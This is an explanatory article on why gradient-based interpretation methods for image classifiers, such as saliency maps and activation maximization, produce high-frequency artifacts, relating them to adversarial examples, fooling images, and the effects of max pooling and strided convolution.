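# High-frequency artifacts and adversarial fragility in methods for interpreting vision networks

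## Image classifiers, input gradients and two kinds of explanation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "lemon". The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn millions of numerical parameters from labelled photographs. Nobody writes down the rules that such a network applies, so people have to work out afterwards why it gave a certain answer. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described two main threads of research on this problem. Feature visualization synthesizes a picture that strongly activates one part of the network. Attribution starts from an existing picture and marks the pixels that mattered to the output, usually in a saliency map.

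In their common forms, both methods use the derivative of the network's output with respect to the pixels, so they share its problems. The derivative often looks like fine-grained static. An attacker can also follow it to fool the network with a change that nobody can see. Researchers have found many ways to get cleaner pictures from it, but it is much less clear that these pictures are more accurate.

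### From pixels to logits

A colour image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network processes this grid with filters. A filter is a small set of weights that slides across the image. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The course notes in MIT's *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) illustrate this with a single row of ten pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

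0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0

Centring the filter (−1, +1, −1) on each pixel in turn gives:

0, −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0, 0

A simple non-linear function usually follows, most commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(*z*, 0) and so turns every negative number into zero. In this row, the only nonzero output is a 1 at the seventh position, where one white pixel sits between two black ones. The filter detects isolated bright pixels and outputs only zeros for the white bar three pixels wide.

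Each number a filter outputs is the activation of one neuron. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, so *k* filters produce *k* channels. A "unit" is either a single neuron or a whole channel, and a channel's activation is the sum of its neurons' activations.

Later layers run their filters over the channels of the layer before, and their units therefore depend on larger and larger parts of the image. Along the way the grid shrinks. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and a strided convolution moves its filter several pixels at a time. The last layers usually connect every input to every output, and the final one produces a score for each class, the logit. The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used to introduce the plain gradient saliency map had five convolutional layers and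 1,000 logits, and its training set held 1.2 million images. A final function, the softmax, converts the logits $S_c$ into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Networks with sliding filters are designed around the assumption that nearby pixels tend to be related, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* explains. The vision transformer mostly does without this assumption. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image of height *H* and width *W* into square patches of side *P*, which makes *N* = *HW*/*P*² patches. With 16-pixel patches, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the numbers in each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. In the self-attention layers that follow, each patch's vector takes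 in a weighted mixture of information from all the others, however far apart they are in the image. The network processes one extra vector alongside the patches, and a small classification head computes the logits from that vector's final value.

Models that drop the assumption need more training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, their models were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. Pre-training on 14 to 300 million images closed the gap. Both designs are differentiable from the logits back to the pixels, which matters more here than their differences.

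### The input gradient and its two uses

The input gradient $\nabla_x a(x)$ is the list of derivatives of a chosen unit's activation *a*(*x*) with respect to each pixel value in the image *x*. Each entry is the rate at which the activation changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Back-propagation, which is also used to compute weight updates during training, gives the whole gradient in one backward pass.

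In the ten-pixel example, the gradient for the seventh neuron is −1, +1 and −1 on the sixth, seventh and eighth pixels and zero on the rest. For the other nine neurons it is zero everywhere, because a ReLU passes the gradient only where its input is positive. The gradient of an inactive neuron therefore doesn't show which changes to the image would activate it.

Activation maximization uses the gradient repeatedly. It starts from random noise or a blank image and takes many small steps of size η uphill:

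$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_t)$$

The weights of the network stay fixed and only the picture changes. The image at the end is the feature visualization. For the isolated-pixel neuron, once it is active, each step brightens the centre pixel and darkens its two neighbours, and without some limit this would go on forever. Simonyan and colleagues, who wanted a picture of a whole class, maximized the logit minus a penalty on large pixel values:

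$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; S_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

This kind of penalty is a regularizer, meaning any constraint or random transformation meant to make the resulting image look more natural. Without a regularizer, the result is mostly high-frequency noise.

The logit is used instead of the softmax probability because the probability of "panda" also goes up when the scores of the other classes go down, so a picture that maximizes it need not contain much panda. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximizing the probability and got poor pictures. Olah and colleagues also got poor pictures, but were less sure of the reason and suggested that the softmax may be harder to optimize through.

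A saliency map uses the gradient once, on a real photograph $x_0$. The motivation comes from the simplest possible classifier, a linear one with $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight directly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to $x_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the input gradient. Simonyan and colleagues therefore took the absolute value of the gradient, and for a colour image the largest of the three values at each pixel:

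$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}(x_0) \right|$$

Here *i* and *j* locate the pixel and *k* runs over the colours. A bright spot in the map marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. This is a narrower claim than saying the decision depended on that pixel, because the approximation holds only near $x_0$. The map doesn't show what would happen if someone painted over half the picture.

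### Spatial frequency

Much of the trouble with both methods concerns fine detail, and the Fourier transform gives a way to measure how fine. It rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. For a row of *N* pixels $I[0], \dots, I[N-1]$, Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, define it as

$$\hat I[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} I[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}$$

The index *k* is the spatial frequency, the number of full cycles a wave completes across the row. Each coefficient $\hat I[k]$ is a complex number whose magnitude measures how much of that wave the row contains and whose phase gives the position of the wave's peaks.

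The table gives the magnitudes for two rows of eight pixels, a slow ramp and alternating black and white, and for the gradient of the isolated-pixel neuron, padded with zeros to the same length. Pixel brightness runs from 0 (black) to 7 (white). Because the pixel values are real numbers, the magnitudes at frequencies 5 to 7 mirror those at 3 to 1, so the highest frequency is *k* = 4, with one cycle every two pixels.

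| Row | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 28 | 10.5 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Alternating: 0, 7, 0, 7, 0, 7, 0, 7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Gradient: 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.4 | 3 |

The entry at *k* = 0 is the sum of the pixels, which is the same for the ramp and the stripes because they are equally bright on average. The ramp's magnitudes fall steadily as frequency rises. They don't reach zero because the transform treats the row as if it repeated forever, so the jump from 7 back to 0 counts as a sharp edge. The stripes' only other nonzero entry is at the top frequency, *k* = 4. Shifting the stripes by one pixel, to 7, 0, 7, 0 and so on, changes the phase of that entry by half a cycle but leaves every magnitude the same.

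In two dimensions, the waves run across the image in every direction, and a one-pixel checkerboard has the highest frequency both horizontally and vertically. Like the ramp, photographs have most of their content at low frequencies. An input gradient has the same shape as the image, so it also has a Fourier transform. The third row of the table shows that a correctly computed gradient can be mostly high-frequency, because the neuron responds to contrast between adjacent pixels.

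### Adversarial examples and robust models

An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly so that the network's output changes greatly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such images by searching for the perturbation that maximized the network's prediction error. People could hardly perceive the changes. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different images, which suggests that the effect is not specific to one training run. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses this definition, with a very small distance $\lVert x - \tilde x \rVert$ between the original image $x$ and the altered image $\tilde x$.

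"Small" needs a ruler. A perturbation budget ε caps the change δ = $\tilde x$ − *x* under a stated norm, and two norms are common:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, while an ℓ2 budget limits the change to the image as a whole. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If values run from 0 to 1 and each one changes by 1/255, a single brightness level, the ℓ∞ size of the change is about 0.004 and its ℓ2 size is about 1.5. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 would also allow an attacker to change two values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

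The attack and the saliency map come from the same linear approximation. Near the original image, a change δ moves a logit by roughly the dot product of δ and the gradient *w*. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the largest increase comes from moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the logit by ε times the sum of all the $|w_i|$. If the entries of *w* averaged 0.01 in size (an invented figure), moving each value by one brightness level would add about 6 to the logit and multiply the odds of that class by roughly 400, provided the other logits stayed the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such linear behaviour is the main cause of the vulnerability, rather than non-linearity and overfitting, as others had guessed. Activation maximization follows the same gradient, but with no limit on the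 size of the change and usually without starting from a photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on adversarial examples, an early form of adversarial training. The usual modern statement is a min-max problem. With θ for the network's weights, *y* for the correct label and *L* for the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), training looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

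For each image, the inner maximization finds the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. A robust model is one whose outputs change little under small perturbations, and adversarial training is the standard way to get one. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) lists several studies in which adversarial training also made input gradients easier for people to interpret.

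One hypothesis is that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they learn non-robust features. A robust feature is a pattern that still predicts the class under any perturbation within the budget. A non-robust feature also predicts the class on real images, but a small perturbation can reverse that prediction. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the hypothesis, characterizing non-robust features as highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to humans, and adds that researchers had reached no consensus on the cause of the vulnerability. If the hypothesis is right, some of what looks like noise in an explanation is information the network relies on.

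### Faithfulness, plausibility and the question of cleaning up

An explanation can be judged by its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what the network computes, or by its *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to a person. The distinction is clearest in research on language models, where *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Under the definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be plausible even when the model's answer is wrong.

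Tests of saliency maps can easily measure how well the maps locate an object instead of how faithfully they show what the network relied on. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and got 46.4% of the images wrong. The winner got 29.9% wrong, but its method had learned from annotated object locations and theirs had not. Their result is respectable for a method trained without boxes, and it shows that the gradient tends to concentrate on the object. It is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful. If a network recognized boats mainly by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail the test.

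Different attribution methods often disagree, so comparing several maps doesn't settle how to explain a prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also note that an attacker can change an attribution map almost arbitrarily while barely changing the prediction.

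The natural response to a grainy, unstable explanation is to smooth it, either by averaging or filtering the gradients or by replacing the network with a smoother version before computing them. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) conclude that much of the grain reflects the network itself rather than noise. ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, so a smoothed explanation in effect describes a smoother network than the one that made the prediction.

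The isolated-pixel neuron shows how smoothing a gradient can destroy evidence. Its gradient is (−1, +1, −1). Blurring that with a textbook smoothing filter, (¼, ½, ¼), gives (−¼, −¼, 0, −¼, −¼), which assigns no importance to the bright pixel that activated the neuron. We can tell that the blur removed evidence because we can read the neuron's filter. Nobody can read a deep network that way, and some of the fine pattern in its gradients may well come from pooling and striding and have nothing to do with pandas. It is therefore hard to tell whether cleaning up an explanation of such a network removes noise or evidence.

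## What activation maximization produces without regularization

Activation maximization first worked on very small pictures. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method as a search for the input that most excites a unit, among all inputs of a fixed norm ρ:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} a(x)$$

They set each pixel to a random value between 0 and 1, then repeatedly took a step along the input gradient and rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images, until the activation had almost stopped rising. For *a* they used the unit's summed input before the non-linearity, which usually has a nonzero gradient even when a ReLU unit is inactive. The only constraint was the fixed norm, ρ. For a linear unit with weights *w*, the image that maximizes the activation under this constraint is ρ*w*/‖*w*‖,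 which is a rescaled picture of the filter.

Erhan and colleagues got surprisingly good pictures of units up to the third layer in networks trained on either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of photographs of 12 by 12 pixels. Some units in the digit networks gave shapes resembling digits, and units in the patch networks gave gratings and corners. For each unit, nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same picture, which was fairly specific to that unit. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the starts no longer converged on one picture. They suspected that the method had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple, though they thought convolutional networks would probably give good pictures for larger inputs too.

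### From random noise to a full-size picture

Without further constraints, activation maximization in convolutional networks raises a unit's activation over hundreds of steps but produces no recognizable object. On a full-size image, the first backward pass gives a gradient that is nonzero at almost every pixel in the unit's receptive field, so almost all of these pixels change, most by too little to notice.

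*Feature Visualization* reports that activation maximization without regularization on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, produces noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns that the network nevertheless responds to strongly. Careful tuning of the step size did not help. After enough steps, some of what the neuron really detects tends to appear, but the high-frequency patterns still dominate the image.

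*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) reports that images optimized without regularization contain extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs with no overall arrangement. All of these raise the objective. The objective doesn't penalize pixels that are far too bright, and a channel's activation is summed over positions, so an image with ten dog's eyes can score higher than one with two. Yosinski and colleagues noted that even when part of the image already shows the object that excites the unit, the gradient at the remaining pixels is generally nonzero. The background therefore fills with patterns that each raise the activation a little.

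### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, measured how confidently a classifier can label pictures that people can't recognize. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of one class's softmax probability until AlexNet, a convolutional network, assigned that class a probability of 99.99%. Most of the resulting pictures were unrecognizable. Simonyan and colleagues had earlier made similar pictures with a penalty on large pixel values and found dog faces and fox ears in them, but did not report the network's confidence. When Nguyen and colleagues added a regularizer, the pictures became more recognizable and the confidence dropped slightly.

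"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" used the term fooling images for unrecognisable pictures that a network classifies with high confidence, and produced them both with and without gradients. The gradient-free method was an evolutionary algorithm that altered images at random and kept, for each class, the one with the highest probability so far. When it altered pixel values directly, the results looked like television static. On a small network for handwritten digits, this static reached 99.99% confidence in under 50 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Median confidence rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations when the algorithm instead evolved small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition.

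The images generated from formulas are not noisy. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many images repeat one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence fell slightly in many cases. Because the search for these images never used the input gradient, they show that strong responses to unnatural images are a property of the network itself. They also show that an unnatural image need not be high-frequency, so the fine static in unregularized feature visualizations needs a separate explanation.

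The evolved pictures partly exploit properties that different networks share. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random initial weights agreed on the top class for 64% of the pictures, far above chance for 1,000 classes. Much of the extreme confidence was specific to one network, since both were at least 99% confident in the same class for only 6% of the pictures.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining with an extra class for fooling images. On digits, 15 rounds of this made no difference. On ImageNet, median confidence in newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had apparently learned to detect the generator's style, since it also assigned the extra class to 45 of 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of formula.

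### Why tiny changes add up

A picture can excite a unit without showing anything because the unit adds up a very large number of small contributions. The ℓ∞ attack exploits the same sum, which is easiest to calculate for a linear unit, $a(x) = w^\top x$. Suppose that each of its *n* = 150,528 weights, one for every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, is either +0.001 or −0.001. With ε = 1/255, each move along a weight's sign adds only about 0.000004, but no two of them cancel:

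$$\Delta a = \sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i) = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 = \frac{150{,}528 \times 0.001}{255} \approx 0.59$$

If the signs of the moves are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the typical total is

$$\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2 = \frac{\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001}{255} \approx 0.0015$$

The ratio is √*n*, or about 388. Both changes move every value by exactly one level, so they are the same size under the usual norms, and a person could not see either.

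Under simple assumptions, the invisible change's effect of 0.59 is about six times that of an ordinary photograph. If the photograph's values typically lie 0.25 from their average (an invented figure) and the signs of the weights are unrelated to its content, then, measured from that average, it moves the activation up or down by about 0.25 × 0.001 × 388, or 0.1. An image with the same contrast, but with every pixel value shifted from the average in the direction of its weight's sign, would raise the activation by about 38. Activation maximization moves toward that image.

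When the weights differ in size, the ratio becomes ‖*w*‖₁/‖*w*‖₂, which lies between 1 and √*n*. For the isolated-pixel neuron it is 3/√3, or about 1.7. A filter that covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours has 363 weights, so its ratio is at most about 19. The accumulation is therefore weak for a neuron near the input but can be very strong for one that depends on the whole picture. A deep network is linear only close to a given image, but activation maximization recomputes the gradient at every step, so the accumulation happens again at each one.

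Random changes tend to cancel out, so most do almost nothing, which may also explain why the evolutionary algorithm struggled when it altered the raw pixels of AlexNet's input images. But when Yosinski and colleagues pointed a webcam at a scene containing none of the 1,000 classes, the predicted probabilities varied noticeably, often because of camera noise alone. If no logit stands out, a small change can reorder them.

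### Why the pattern is fine-grained

The sum ε‖*w*‖₁ doesn't depend on where in the image the positive and negative weights lie. If all the weights were positive, the best change would brighten the whole image evenly, which is the lowest possible frequency. If they were positive on the left half and negative on the right, the best change would brighten the left and darken the right. The change looks high-frequency only if neighbouring weights, or neighbouring entries of the gradient, have opposite signs.

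A gradient looks like static if its neighbouring entries are unrelated, even if their signs don't alternate strictly as on a checkerboard. This is because random signs spread their energy evenly over all the waves that fit on the pixel grid, and about four-fifths of those waves have a frequency above half the horizontal maximum. It doesn't explain why a network trained on photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are usually similar, has such a gradient.

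*Feature Visualization* attributes an important part of the high-frequency patterns to pooling and strided convolution, but says the cause was not fully understood. Yosinski and colleagues suggested another mechanism. Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, and in the first layer of the networks the group examined, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five with the highest. To respond about equally to both groups, a second-layer unit needs weights about 17 times as large on the high-frequency filters. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights, so a step along the gradient would change fine patterns much more than coarse ones.

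Yosinski and colleagues called this explanation tentative. They assumed that a filter's average activation represents its whole range, and they gave no measurements of the second-layer weights, which the argument depends on. But if they are right, the high frequencies come partly from something useful that the network learned, and replacing the pooling layers would not eliminate them.

### How far the likeness to adversarial examples goes

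*Feature Visualization* claims that optimization without constraints produces adversarial examples. Activation maximization and adversarial attacks both use gradients, though in different settings. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) built an attack from activation maximization and tested it on a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

| | Adversarial example | Unregularized feature visualization | Fooling image (by gradient) |
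|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | A correctly classified photograph | Random noise | The average image plus a little noise |
| Budget | A small ε | None, or a fixed norm for the whole image | None; the run stops at 99.99% confidence |
| Target | A wrong class, or any error | Any unit | The probability of one class |
| What a person sees | The original photograph | Noise and fine patterns | Mostly nothing recognizable |

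The linear calculation applies to all three columns. In each case, many pixels change in the directions given by the gradient, and their effects add up. This similarity is good evidence that an image can strongly activate a unit without resembling what the unit detects in photographs. Adding an invisible pattern to a picture of something else can produce a high activation.

It is much weaker evidence that the patterns themselves are the same. The gradient at a photograph usually differs from the gradient at random noise because different ReLUs are active. The images also end up in different parts of input space. Nguyen and colleagues picture an adversarial example as lying just across a decision boundary from a real photograph, and a fooling image as lying deep inside a class's region, far from the photographs. Such regions can be very large because a classifier is trained only to separate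 the classes from one another, not to give low confidence to images unlike any of them.

Their evolved images support this distinction. Since an invisible change can switch a photograph from one class to another, they had thought evolution might produce nearly the same picture for every class. Instead the pictures were very diverse, and many had recognizable elements of the target class, so they were not just imperceptible variations on a common background. Similar pictures appeared mainly for related classes, such as three kinds of lizard.

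Adversarial perturbations and the static in an unregularized feature visualization could both contain non-robust features, so comparing the two does not show that the fine patterns are meaningless.

### The same failure in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run into this problem with newer networks and with targets other than single units. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, worked with concept vectors. A concept vector *v* is a direction in the space of a layer's activations that separates pictures containing some concept, such as "car", from pictures without it. With *f*(*x*) for the layer's activations, they looked for the image that maximizes

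$$\frac{f(x)^\top v}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

Dividing by the norm removes any reward for making all the activations larger. Yet they report that naively optimizing the normalized quantity often produces high-frequency artifacts similar to those in adversarial examples, so that reward can't be the whole cause. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the same failure for optimization in pixel space. Both papers treat it as a known difficulty and go straight to a remedy without measuring it.

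Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied activation maximization to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise over many steps. This one works on a compressed form of the picture, called the latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The researchers optimized the latent and compared raw channels with features from a sparse autoencoder as targets in the same layer. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A raw channel often responds to several unrelated things, whereas each dictionary feature is meant to stand for only one.

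Their most effective measure was to start from an image made by "steering", which means adding the target's direction to the layer's activations while the model generates a picture. They then tested further regularizers one after another, judging the results by eye on six raw channels and six autoencoder features (two of each for the number of steps).

| Change | Raw channels | Autoencoder features |
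|---|---|---|
| Random noise as the start, instead of a steered picture | Noise on all six | Noise on all six |
| No random shifts, rotations and scalings | Dense, repeating high-frequency artifacts | Mixed results |
| Weakening the high frequencies in the gradient | Better on four, worse on one | Better on three, no difference on three |
| A light penalty on differences between neighbouring values | Cleaner on most, but one lost its feather texture | Washed out on most |
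| 1,000 to 2,000 steps instead of 100, at the higher step sizes | Visible high-frequency artifacts | Similar |

The top row is the most important because it shows that autoencoder features, which are supposed to be cleaner targets, collapsed into noise from a random start just as the raw channels did. Different starting points may explain why the bottom row seems to contradict *Feature Visualization*, where longer runs began to reveal the real feature. A run can spoil a plausible starting picture, but there is little to spoil when it starts from noise.

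With the regularizers in place, the autoencoder features gave much clearer pictures than the raw channels. One raw channel produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Another produced butterfly shapes at one stage of the denoising process, but at two other stages it produced noise that changed with the random seed. One autoencoder feature consistently produced diagonal strokes, and the real images that activated it had a diagonal composition but no object in common. Another autoencoder feature produced human figures at two of the three stages examined.

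Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute any difference between the two kinds of target to the autoencoder, but after tuning they also used different regularizers for each and steered the starting images at different strengths. They interpret the raw channels' activations, which were about three times the normal level, as a sign of adversarial maxima, but the diagonal-stroke feature exceeded its normal level by nearly as much. They tested only one layer of one model and did not measure clarity numerically.

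Steering can also make the evidence circular by putting the feature's content into the starting image before optimization begins. For one autoencoder feature, strong steering alone produced a clear picture of flowers, and the optimized picture also showed flowers. The diagonal strokes are better evidence because the steered pictures for that feature had no consistent diagonal structure.

Early convolutional layers were an exception. Szokalski and Modrzejewski got clear geometric and colour patterns from them using a naive version of the method, without an autoencoder or the full set of regularizers. They attribute this to the short path of the gradient, which passes back through only a few convolutional blocks to reach the input and so picks up less high-frequency noise.

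## How pooling and strided convolution put high frequencies into the gradient

Back-propagation computes the derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel by multiplying the layer derivatives along each route from the pixel to the logit and adding up the products. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) divides the factors in these products into convolution weights, which are the same for every image, and factors from ReLU and max pooling, which depend on the activations and therefore on the image. In layers that shrink the grid, two neighbouring pixels can have very different sums, either because one has more routes than the other or because max pooling has blocked some of the routes.

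### Uneven overlap in strided convolution

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains the effect of unequal routes in networks that generate images. These networks build a large grid from a small one by deconvolution, which multiplies each value of the small grid by a filter and adds the result to a patch of the large grid. The backward pass through an ordinary convolution applies the same operation to the gradient, so checkerboard patterns can appear there too.

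Take a filter of width 3 that moves two pixels at a time, and number the pixels from 0. The first output depends on pixels 0, 1 and 2, the second on 2, 3 and 4, and the third on 4, 5 and 6. Away from the edges, every even-numbered pixel contributes to two outputs and every odd-numbered pixel to one. If all the weights are 1 and the gradient arriving at each output is also 1, the gradient at pixels 1 to 4 is 1, 2, 1, 2. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical counts multiply:

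$$\begin{matrix} 1 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 4 \end{matrix}$$

Some pixels have four times the gradient of others purely because of their position in the grid. People call this pattern a checkerboard, though it is mostly crossed stripes. It is the sum of a constant 2.25, horizontal and vertical one-pixel stripes with an amplitude of 0.75 each, and a true checkerboard with an amplitude of 0.25.

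A filter of width 4 with the same stride doesn't have this problem, because every pixel contributes to exactly two outputs. In general, the overlap is uneven whenever the stride doesn't divide the filter's width.

The counts alone don't determine whether the gradient stays flat, because real filters have unequal weights. With a stride of 2, a flat incoming gradient stays flat only if the weights in the odd positions of the filter have the same sum as those in the even positions. The smoothing filter (¼, ½, ¼) meets this condition despite its width of 3, because ¼ + ¼ = ½. This is one reason to use anti-aliased downsampling, which blurs the grid before skipping pixels. The width-4 filter (1, 0, 1, 0) doesn't meet the condition, and it turns a flat gradient of ones into 2, 0, 2, 0. Odena and colleagues found that networks rarely learn to balance their weights completely, and that filters with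 even overlap often cause similar but milder artifacts.

For the isolated-pixel filter (−1, +1, −1), the stride determines whether the gradient of the summed pre-ReLU outputs is the same at every pixel. At stride 1, the gradient is −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 everywhere. At stride 2, it alternates between +1 and −2 from one pixel to the next.

Strided layers deeper in the network add coarser patterns, because one step on their grid covers several pixels of the image. In the image generators that Odena and colleagues examined, deconvolution in the last layer alone gave a pattern that repeated every two pixels, and deconvolution in the last two layers gave periods of two and four. These patterns were present before any training. They also tested the gradient more directly by training a generator on the input gradient of a second network that judged its images. The generated images had strong two-pixel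 artifacts when the judging network began with a stride-2 convolution, but only very mild ones when it began with an ordinary convolution. Odena and colleagues judged all of these results by eye.

### Max pooling and average pooling

Suppose a 2×2 block contains the activations 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Max pooling outputs 0.9, and a slight change to any of the other three values has no effect. The backward pass therefore sends the whole gradient to the position of the 0.9 and zero to the other three. Average pooling outputs the mean, 0.4, and sends a quarter of the gradient to each position.

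The table gives one-dimensional versions on a row of eight inputs that wraps around at the ends. The gradient arriving at each of the four outputs is 1. The magnitudes come from the Fourier transform defined earlier, where *k* = 4 is the highest frequency.

| Layer | Gradient at the inputs | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 3, stride 2, all weights 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
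| Width 4, stride 2, all weights 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max pooling, first of each pair largest | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Max pooling, largest position varies | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Average pooling | ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A strided convolution leaves its pattern in the same place for every image, while max pooling scatters the gradient according to which activations are largest. Odena and colleagues saw both regular checkerboards and less organized artifacts in images from DeepDream, a form of activation maximization that excites a whole layer. They believed that max pooling caused the less organized ones.

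The gradient is calculated correctly. The other three activations in the block don't affect the output unless a change makes one of them the maximum. But if the second-largest activation were 0.89 instead of 0.4, raising it by 0.02 would change the output, even though its gradient would be zero. "Artifact" here means that a correct derivative poorly predicts the effect of changes of a realistic size.

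### Measuring the gradient layer by layer

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much high-frequency content each layer adds. They computed the two-dimensional Fourier transform of a saliency map or gradient, averaged the magnitudes over 1,000 images, and averaged over all directions to get one value per frequency. They summarized these values by the slope of the best-fitting straight line. A steep downward slope means that fine detail is weak, and a slope near zero means that it is strong.

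Saliency maps computed from the input gradient had more high-frequency content than maps from methods that only query the network's predictions. RISE, one such query-only method, repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the prediction changes.

Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient backward through ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, to find where the fine detail came from. The slope jumped towards zero at each max-pooling step between blocks of layers and stayed roughly stable within a block. They caution that slopes from different blocks are not comparable because the grid changes size between them, so the jumps are hard to interpret on their own. Comparing different networks at the same layer is more reliable, and they did this in two ways.

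An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend. Yosinski and colleagues had tentatively suggested that the patterns arise mainly because a trained network amplifies the fine detail that photographs lack. The untrained network's result counts against this, since photographs had no influence on its weights. The control is less informative about max pooling, because random filters contain as much fine structure as coarse and could add high frequencies to the gradient without pooling.

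The other comparison was with a ResNet50 that used average pooling, and its gradient had clearly less high-frequency content. The main text describes only replacing max pooling with average pooling, but according to the appendix, Muzellec and colleagues also replaced the strided convolutions. The result is therefore evidence that downsampling adds high frequencies to the gradient, but it doesn't separate the effect of max pooling from that of strided convolution.

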